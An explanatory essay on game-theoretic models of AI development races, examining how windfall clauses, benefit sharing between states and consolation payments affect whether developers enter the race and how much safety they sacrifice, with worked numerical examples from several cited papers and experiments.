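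If no disaster happens, the winner's payoff is 1. A losing firm's payoff is 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds a rival winning. Under the clause, the winner donates part of the prize to good causes, which firms value less than their own profits.

Suppose e is 0.5, the winner donates half the prize, and firms value each unit of donations at 0.7. The winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.85. A loser's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because it values donated money more than money a rival keeps.

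A firm that never competed would presumably value the donations as much as the loser does, so the loser's gain isn't a consolation prize for competing. The incentive to enter depends on the difference between winning and not winning, which the clause reduces from 0.5 to 0.25. An outsider with a 20% chance of winning and an entry cost of 0.08 would expect to gain 0.02 by entering without the clause and lose 0.03 by entering with it.

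This calculation ignores the risk of disaster. In the model, firms take more care under the clause, so winning is more likely to be worth something. Under Bova and colleagues' formulas, the advantage of winning then falls by 15% to 50% in this example, depending on how far ahead the leader is. The clause still discourages entry, but perhaps only a little.

Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to sign when a race has more of them, because a crowded race is more dangerous. By their formulas, two firms would pledge the whole prize if they regarded the donations as no more than 42% as bad as a disaster. With five firms, the limit is 67%. But they are comparing separate races, and the clause never changes how many firms take part in a race.

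The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so that firms cannot leave the promise to others. If new developers could enter, this condition, read literally, would let a newcomer release all the others from their promises by refusing to sign.

### Who would control the donations

An online essay, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause could make winning more attractive to the people who run AI companies, because they would probably have a lot of influence over where the donations went and could support political causes they cared about.

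A commenter illustrated the argument with a chief executive who owns 10% of a company. Without the clause, the executive receives 10% of the profits. If the company has to donate half its profits, the executive receives only 5% but decides how to spend the donated 50%. In this example, the executive is better off with the clause if he or she values a dollar to give away at more than ten cents of personal income.

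The clause could also make losing worse. Rival executives often own shares in the winning company through pensions and index funds, so they receive some of its profits whether or not they compete. The clause would take part of that money and give control of it to the winner, whose politics they might strongly oppose. A founder deciding whether to start a laboratory would therefore gain more by winning and receive less by staying out.

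Another commenter objected that the original proposal sends the money to a trust that the developer does not control. The essay's author replied that they knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have great discretion over its makeup. The author also doubted that board oversight would help much, since many technology companies have weak boards. The author agreed that letting shareholders direct the donations would reduce the executive's incentive to race, but added that for shareholders who already give to charity, such a donation might be no different from an ordinary dividend.

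The objection depends on terms that nobody has settled. O'Keefe and colleagues want accountable distributors, but they also suggest giving companies some influence over spending to persuade them to sign. Giving a company more influence makes it easier to persuade, but also increases what its managers gain by winning. The essay's solution is for all companies to choose the same beneficiaries in advance. For example, they could all agree to send everyone in the world an equal amount of cash, which would make the clause a plain dividend again.

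### Paying states not to compete

Proposals for sharing benefits between states are more likely to reward staying out of the race. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading AI states could promise others some of their financial windfall, along with useful technology, so that those states don't pursue risky development of their own. If the promise is believable, a state may gain more by cutting its AI investment and accepting the benefits than by entering a race it would probably lose.

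In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a broader agreement led by the United States and its allies. Member states would regulate the most advanced AI within their borders, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Benefits would go especially to members in the Global South, and might include cash, cheaper access to AI models, or help in adapting them to local needs.

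A member could still have frontier developers as long as it regulated them, so the payment is for joining and following the rules, not for staying out of frontier development. But the states that gain most from advanced AI would have to contribute, so a poorer member whose own developer succeeded might go from receiving money to paying it. That would make entry somewhat less attractive.

The agreement would also make competing more costly for states outside it, by cutting off their access to AI chips and large data centres. In the example, the outsider with a 10% chance of winning enters if competing costs 8 but stays out if it costs 12, even if nobody pays it to. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty, similarly allows sales of AI chips to treaty members but not to other states.

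Some benefits could help a recipient compete later. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the computing power and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained AI model works). According to the commentary on the draft treaty, chips are useful for only a few years, but a state that built up its own chip industry as a member could keep making them long after it withdrew. The draft therefore treats sales of manufacturing equipment more cautiously than sales of chips.

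Cash and revocable access to AI systems carry less of this risk, but they leave the recipient dependent on the provider. Dennis and colleagues point out that a leading state could suddenly withdraw the benefits, and that recipients who had planned around them might be left more vulnerable than before. A provider might also forbid recipients from developing competing models. That would keep them out of the race, but it would defeat the purpose for countries that want benefit sharing to help them build their own AI industry.

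### Knowledge instead of money

A leader could also compensate a laggard with knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states whose research gradually improves AI and might produce a transformative system. Under the deal they study, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

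Paying a laggard not to race can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. Suppose the leader pays cash each year and keeps its discoveries to itself. The laggard falls further behind, until it no longer has a realistic chance of catching up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would rather start racing shortly before the payments end. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal may never begin.

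A single large payment at the start has a different problem, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to return to the race. Cash works in some versions of the model, including a few in which sharing knowledge doesn't. It is most likely to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but a transformative system is still far off.

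When ordinary advances are valuable and much depends on who wins, Stafford and Trager find that a deal may be possible only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of their numerical examples, both states accept a deal if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries.

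Sharing knowledge unconditionally could have the opposite effect. Suppose it raises the weaker outsider's chance of winning from 5% to 9%, with the first prize still at 100. Entering is then worth 1, so the outsider joins the race. But if the outsider receives a continuing supply of knowledge worth 5 that stops when it enters, it is 4 better off staying out.

Dennis and colleagues warn that shared technology can draw in a laggard, citing *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In some cases in that paper's model, a weak laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could therefore remove its reason for restraint.

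Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical example. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Technology sharing is one reason, and another is that some countries relied on nuclear-armed allies for protection.

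In the cited research, countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, while joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Civilian help makes a weapons programme easier, but the threat of losing that help gives a country a reason not to start one.

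### Proposals from 2026

Senator Sanders's plan for the American public to own half of the AI companies would pay people whether or not they had built an AI system. If it applied to every developer, including newcomers, the weaker outsider's first prize would fall to 50, and entering would be worth −5.5. If it applied only to today's largest companies, a newcomer could still win the full 100. The plan might then encourage entry if it led the large companies to invest less.

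Morin (2026) describes early talks about a voluntary transfer from OpenAI to the US government for the public's benefit. As of July 2026 the talks had produced no terms, and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. The government had already converted grants and a defence award into a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. If the government took a stake only in OpenAI, OpenAI's other shareholders would have less to win, but a rival would still receive nothing for competing.

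OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes spreading some of the benefits through research. According to The Decoder, it calls for a network of AI-powered laboratories at universities, community colleges and hospitals to test hypotheses generated by AI. These laboratories would use AI to do science, so funding them wouldn't directly reward anyone for trying to build a better model than OpenAI's.

Another proposal would pay people for the data used to train AI models. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* describes how to estimate how much different kinds of data improve a model, and suggests paying contributors in shares. A company with valuable data could collect this payment without building a model, and could keep collecting it after entering the race if it went on supplying its data to others. For developers, the scheme would mainly be an additional cost.

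*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from an Oxford research group, combines sharing money with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Cash that everyone receives would not encourage entry. Help in building AI would make entry cheaper, while limits on dangerous capabilities could make it harder.

None of these schemes pays a developer for having competed and lost. Naudé and Dimitri propose that governments buy AI systems that fall short of AGI. This comes closer to doing so, because a developer has to build something to be paid.

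### Would the winner pay?

An outsider must consider the chance that the winner will break its promise. Suppose that any winner, including the outsider itself, would pay with probability q. If the money is promised to losing entrants, entering is worth −3 + 3.75q to the weaker outsider, so it enters only if q is at least 80%.

A less reliable promise can still keep a developer out. If the money goes to those that refrain, entering is worth 2 − 7q to the outsider with a 10% chance of winning, where q is the probability that the winner pays. The outsider stays out if it believes this probability is above about 29%. These thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but they show that a promise can affect entry even when developers don't fully trust it.

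There are good reasons to doubt that such a promise could be enforced. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a developer with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might defeat legal challenges, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach and strong enforcement powers, giving the distributors shares in the company, and letting them use any AI that would otherwise give the company an advantage in court. The small payments due at lower profits would also give everyone some practice before the sums became enormous.

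Simple accounting tricks would be easier to prevent. The clause could cover subsidiaries' profits, so a company couldn't avoid paying by moving profits between them. Selling the AI system to a company that had not signed wouldn't help much either, because the sale price would count as profit.

A winner might also have reasons to pay willingly. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that extreme profits could lead governments to tax the company heavily or seize it, and that donating some of the money might reduce this risk. Their example is Union Minière, which made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor refused, not wanting to draw attention to the size of the profits.

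Developers are most likely to sign while the promise looks cheap. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their 2060 example, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million, discounting the future at 10% a year. By the same method, a 10% chance of owing the same annual amount starting in ten years would have an expected cost of about $170 billion. They expect companies to become less willing to sign as the prospect of a windfall becomes clearer.

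Bova and colleagues are more optimistic. They find that firms seldom want to abandon the clause after learning one another's capabilities, because it makes the race safer. But a leader far enough ahead would be fully safe without the clause, and so better off without it unless it valued the donations as highly as its own profits. By their formulas, this happens about 56% of the time in the two-firm race they treat as typical.

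Their argument also concerns what firms want during the race. Once a firm has won safely, the clause has served its purpose and the donation is only a cost. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might break its promise, but they rely on firms finding a credible way to commit themselves, since all of them stand to gain from a safer race.

Promises between states have a mixed record. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that countries that provide genetic resources for medical research usually don't receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products, despite several international agreements. Wiaterek and Snoeij also expect rivalry between the United States and China to influence who gets the benefits of AI. A state might therefore receive benefits for being a useful ally, whether or not it has stayed out of the race.

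### Who counts as a contestant?

A payment to losing developers requires someone to decide who competed, which a dividend for everyone does not. It could also attract people who have no intention of building advanced AI. Suppose a token laboratory costs 1 to set up and has no chance of winning. If six of these join the four losing entrants, each of the ten receives 2. Each token laboratory makes a profit of 1, but the weaker outsider would now expect to lose 2.1 by entering with a serious project, so the payment would attract only token laboratories.

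A scheme could set a minimum standard, such as an amount of computing power or a score on a test of AI ability. O'Keefe suggests that states could identify possible frontier developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing. The standard would have to be high enough to exclude token laboratories, but raising it would also make qualifying more expensive for weaker developers that were serious about competing.

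Payments for staying out have a similar problem, because almost anyone can claim to have stayed out. If a hundred outsiders shared the 20, each would receive only 0.2, so the outsider with a 10% chance of winning would give up very little by entering. The scheme would have to pay only outsiders that might really have competed.

A benefit-sharing promise could encourage states to start AI programmes so that someone will pay them to stop. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader may be willing to share knowledge only with a laggard that is close enough to be a threat. A state too far behind to get a deal therefore has a reason to catch up a little first. Similarly, in the negotiations over the nuclear treaty, the superpowers were particularly concerned to win over countries that could soon build weapons.

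The leader also has to know whether the laggard has stopped. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that does research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. In some cases the laggard would gain from this, so the leader refuses to share anything. In others the laggard has no reason to cheat, even if nobody can inspect it, because a transformative system is so far off or accidents are so harmful that secret research isn't worthwhile.

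They also argue that a large secret programme would be hard to hide, because a state would have to hire many people and acquire a lot of equipment. O'Keefe is more cautious about verification. Features built into AI chips might eventually show how a state has used the chips, but he says nobody yet knows how well these features would work against a determined and well-funded opponent.

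## What an added developer does to the danger

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a payoff for partial success can bring a second team into the race to build advanced AI, but the teams don't choose how much care to take. Several other models include that choice. In most of them, a race with more developers is more dangerous, but in one, the danger is greatest with two developers.

### Cutting corners to finish first

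Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in a journal in 2016). In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e again measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

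Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If e and μ are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

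The table gives the risk of disaster under the paper's formulas when e is 0.5. When μ is larger, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

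Five teams are safer than two in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners and the strongest team always wins, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak, which is less likely with more teams.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team's lead limits how careful it can be. If it were more careful, the second team would gain by taking less care and overtaking it. The winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. That lead tends to be smaller with five teams than with two, so the risk rises in the last row.

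A newcomer known to be weaker than the top two teams doesn't change the gap between them. Suppose those teams have capabilities of 3 and 2.8, so the winner's safety level is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. A newcomer at 2.5 leaves the risk at 60%. One at 2.9 raises it to 80%, and one at 3.3 lowers it to 40% because the new leader is further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, so their averages apply to newcomers who are typically as strong as the other teams. Consolation prizes tend to attract weaker teams, which would add less to the danger in this case.

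A payment to losing teams reduces the difference between winning and losing, much as a smaller e does. When teams know nobody's capability, the risk depends only on μ and on e multiplied by the number of teams, so halving e offsets doubling the number of teams. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, halving e reduces the risk from 50% to zero. If the payment then attracts two more teams, the risk returns to 50%, and a third newcomer raises it to 60%.

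### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety.

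Suppose two firms each have 50 units of computing power and put 30 into speed and 20 into safety. If the same 100 units were split evenly among four firms, and each put 20 into speed and 5 into safety, the total for speed would rise from 60 to 80 and the total for safety would fall from 40 to 20. But a developer drawn in by a consolation prize might add to the industry's total by bringing new money and computing power instead of taking them from the other firms.

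The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they competed, so they may as well compete and hope to win.

A disaster that is equally likely whether or not an outsider competes cancels out of the outsider's decision to enter, just as a dividend that everyone receives does. Suppose the disaster would cost the outsider 1,000 and has a probability of 50% either way. If nothing goes wrong, the outsider has a 10% chance of winning 100, and competing costs 3. Entering is therefore worth 5 − 3 = 2 more than staying out, even though the outsider expects to lose about 500 in both cases. If its entry raised the risk of disaster by one percentage point,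 its expected loss would rise by 10, and it would stay out. So a developer that believes it makes no difference to the danger will enter more readily than one that knows it increases the danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that firms can race at a loss, and calls the conditions under which they do so the "suicide region". Its results are for races in which the winner gets a large prize and later finishers get little, so they don't cover races with a generous payoff for second place.

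The effect of an extra developer also depends on its goals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes help. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer path to advanced AI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI's expected arrival, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

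### Two rivals as the worst case

In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might make the ocean explode. A single bomb would have been enough, however many countries had one. Polborn starts from this example in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). His conclusion about extra competitors differs from the one in his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda.

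Each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser system is stronger, but a catastrophe occurs if the loosest system reaches some unknown level of looseness. A developer's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power α, divided by the sum of all developers' strengths, each raised to the same power. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone.

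A developer that is more careful than its rivals can catch up by taking less care, without adding any risk, so in equilibrium all of them are equally careless. It is always an equilibrium for all of them to be as careless as possible. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, in which no developer gains by being more careless than the rest. A developer without rivals would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

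In one of Polborn's examples, the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, π is 0.1 and α is 30. With these values, a system 5% stronger than its only rival wins 81% of the time. The formula gives a 42% risk with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

However, the formula only ensures that no developer gains from a small step ahead of the others. With five developers at a risk of 32%, one that went 6% further would win 59% of the time instead of 20%, and would be better off. If no developer gains from a larger step either, the risk in the safest equilibrium is about 42% with two developers, 38% with five and 34% with ten. Extra developers still reduce the danger in this example, but much less.

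Polborn's result requires that π is at most 1, meaning that the value of winning is no greater than the harm a catastrophe does to a developer that survives and loses. Who enters also matters, because the developer that most wants to win determines how careless everyone is. In the same example, three developers face a risk of about 40%. A fourth with the same π would lower it to 39%, but a fourth that valued winning three times as much would raise it to about 64%.

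A smaller prize reduces the risk in this model too, as does a smaller α, which makes a lead less decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins.

### Why the models disagree

A developer deciding whether to be less careful weighs a better chance of winning against a greater risk of disaster. The models differ in how this risk changes as rivals join.

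In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. When capabilities are unknown, each team wins half the time in a race of two and a fifth of the time in a race of five. Cutting a given corner adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many teams compete, so cutting corners becomes more attractive as teams join.

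In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than everyone else adds all of the extra risk, whether it has one rival or nine, but it benefits less when it has more rivals. With α at 30, going 1% further raises its chance of winning by about 7.4 percentage points against one rival and 5.2 against four.

Polborn's assumption fits a danger that all the systems share, such as a level of ability beyond which nobody can control any AI. It fits less well if each laboratory could make its own mistake, because ten laboratories would then have ten chances to make one. Developers in his model also give up only strength when they show restraint, whereas firms in the 2026 model have to use resources for safety that they could have spent on speed.

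### How fast three labs race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, while the share for safety stays at 5%.

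A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a value of B, and one lab also wins a prize, Π. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win, and each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. At Gan's value for κ, 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by enough. With N equal labs and a monthly discount rate of r, the threshold is

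Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

A higher threshold means a faster and more dangerous race. With three labs, r at 0.25%, Π at 3 and B at 1, finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a lab for getting its money sooner and 2.5% for better odds of winning the prize. But one lab's delay affects only its own third of the industry's hazard, so the threshold, measured as a reduction across the industry, is three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. If a common rule slowed every lab at once, the threshold would be only 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground to another.

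With these numbers, three racing labs take 18 months and have a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range rather than an estimate.

If B and Π stay the same, the threshold is 5.0% with two labs, 8.25% with three and 10.6% with four, and the risk is 53%, 75% and 81%. The part of the formula that comes from the prize, each lab's private gain from being faster, has the same form as in Polborn's model when B is 1. Unlike Polborn, Gan then multiplies this gain by N, because each lab accounts for only one Nth of the hazard. This step alone reverses the effect of adding competitors on how hard each one races.

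Gan also considers an alternative in which each lab's hazard is fixed, so a fourth lab adds to the industry's hazard instead of sharing in it. Starting from three labs, the threshold becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

When Π is three times B, the threshold is highest with three labs and then falls slightly. Each lab may therefore slow down as others join, much as in Polborn's model. But more labs are adding hazard, and the total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculated cases, which go up to five labs.

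### A flatter prize against more labs

Gan's formula can be used to calculate how many newcomers would cancel the benefit of a flatter prize, though this calculation is not one of Gan's results. In Gan's model, the number of labs is given, and no lab decides whether to enter.

In the three-lab example, the prize and the values the labs keep add up to 6. Suppose a benefit-sharing scheme cuts the prize from 3 to 1.5 and divides the other 1.5 equally among the labs, so each keeps 1.5 instead of 1. Finishing first now matters less, and the threshold falls from 8.25% to 4.5%. If the scheme then attracts newcomers, its effect depends on whether they share the same total or add value of their own.

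| Labs | Prize | Each lab keeps | Threshold | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, original prize | 3 | 1 | 8.25% | 75% |
| 3, flatter prize | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 4, sharing the same total | 1.5 | 1.125 | 6.6% | about 65% |
| 5, sharing the same total | 1.5 | 0.9 | 8.75% | about 78% |
| 4, newcomer adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5% | about 57% |
| 9, each newcomer adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.25% | 75% |

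Gan reports the risks for thresholds of 8.25% and 4.5%, and the approximate risks are interpolations between his paper's figures. If the labs share a fixed total, one newcomer reverses more than half of the reduction in the threshold, and a second reverses the rest. If each newcomer brings its own 1.5, it takes six to restore the original threshold, because the incumbents keep what they had and a lab with more to lose is more careful.

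The alternative assumption about hazard gives fairly similar answers. When the labs share a fixed total, the risk is about 63% with four labs, 74% with five and 81% with six. If each new lab adds 1.5, the risk returns to 75% with about a dozen labs.

The comparison also depends on who receives the money, as with the other ways of sharing the benefits. Suppose the winner gives 1.5 to the public instead of to the labs. The prize is again 1.5, but each of the three labs still keeps only 1. The threshold is 5.75% and the risk is about 59%. This risk is higher than if the winner paid the labs and nobody entered, but lower than if it paid them and even one newcomer entered to share the fixed total. A payment to the public gives outsiders no reason to enter, so it may be the safer choice even though it does less to slow the labs already racing.

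A flatter prize could attract newcomers even if they were as strong as the incumbents. Equally strong labs receive equal shares of the 6 on average, however much of it goes to the winner, so a fourth lab would average 1.5 if there were no catastrophe. With a prize of 3, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is only about 19%, so the newcomer's expected income is 0.28. With a prize of 1.5, the chance is about 35% and the expected income is 0.53. The newcomer has to pay its costs in advance, so the safer race is more worth joining.

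A weaker newcomer would affect the other labs less. Suppose a fourth lab has a 5% chance of winning the flatter prize and adds its own 1.5, and each lab's hazard is fixed. The three strong labs' thresholds fall only from 4.5% to about 4.4%, so most of the added danger comes from the newcomer's own system. That danger would be small if the newcomer never got far enough to build something dangerous, but it could be large if the newcomer was careless and a few months behind.

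Even without newcomers, halving the prize leaves the risk at 49%, compared with 6% under a common rule. Gan's labs also choose a speed once and keep to it, so they can't make slowing down depend on whether the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms respond to each other as they go. When the firms are level and not too far beyond what is safe, both pause, but if they are further beyond it, they race. The model has only two firms, so whether a third would disrupt the pause is an open question.

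### How developers behave when they are behind

A developer that is losing may take more risks, and Gan's calculation with equal labs leaves out this reason to worry about weaker entrants. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with pairs of people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize but could lose everything, and this risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe.

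The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum chance of losing everything was 90% instead of 60%, but found no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The evidence is not strong, because the effect was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis included players' first choices.

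In the experiment, the most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If developers react similarly, a careless newcomer could make the incumbents less careful too, even if it had little chance of winning. However, the players risked only their own earnings, and people might be more careful if their choices could harm everyone.

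In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a version of this game with up to five players. Unsafe choices did not become steadily more or less common as the number of players increased, and the pattern differed between models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was in front and 33% when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in any position. It's unclear how well the models understood the game. Another model the researchers tested in detail remembered the rules almost perfectly but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

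A developer that is behind can also have a reason to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. If one releases its system, the other learns something about whether its own is safe, especially if the two are similar. When tests are unreliable, each firm may therefore hold back and let the other take the risk. When tests are reliable and being first brings a large share of the market, both may release too early. Similar technology makes early release more likely, because a firm that believes both systems are safe has more to lose by letting its rival go first.
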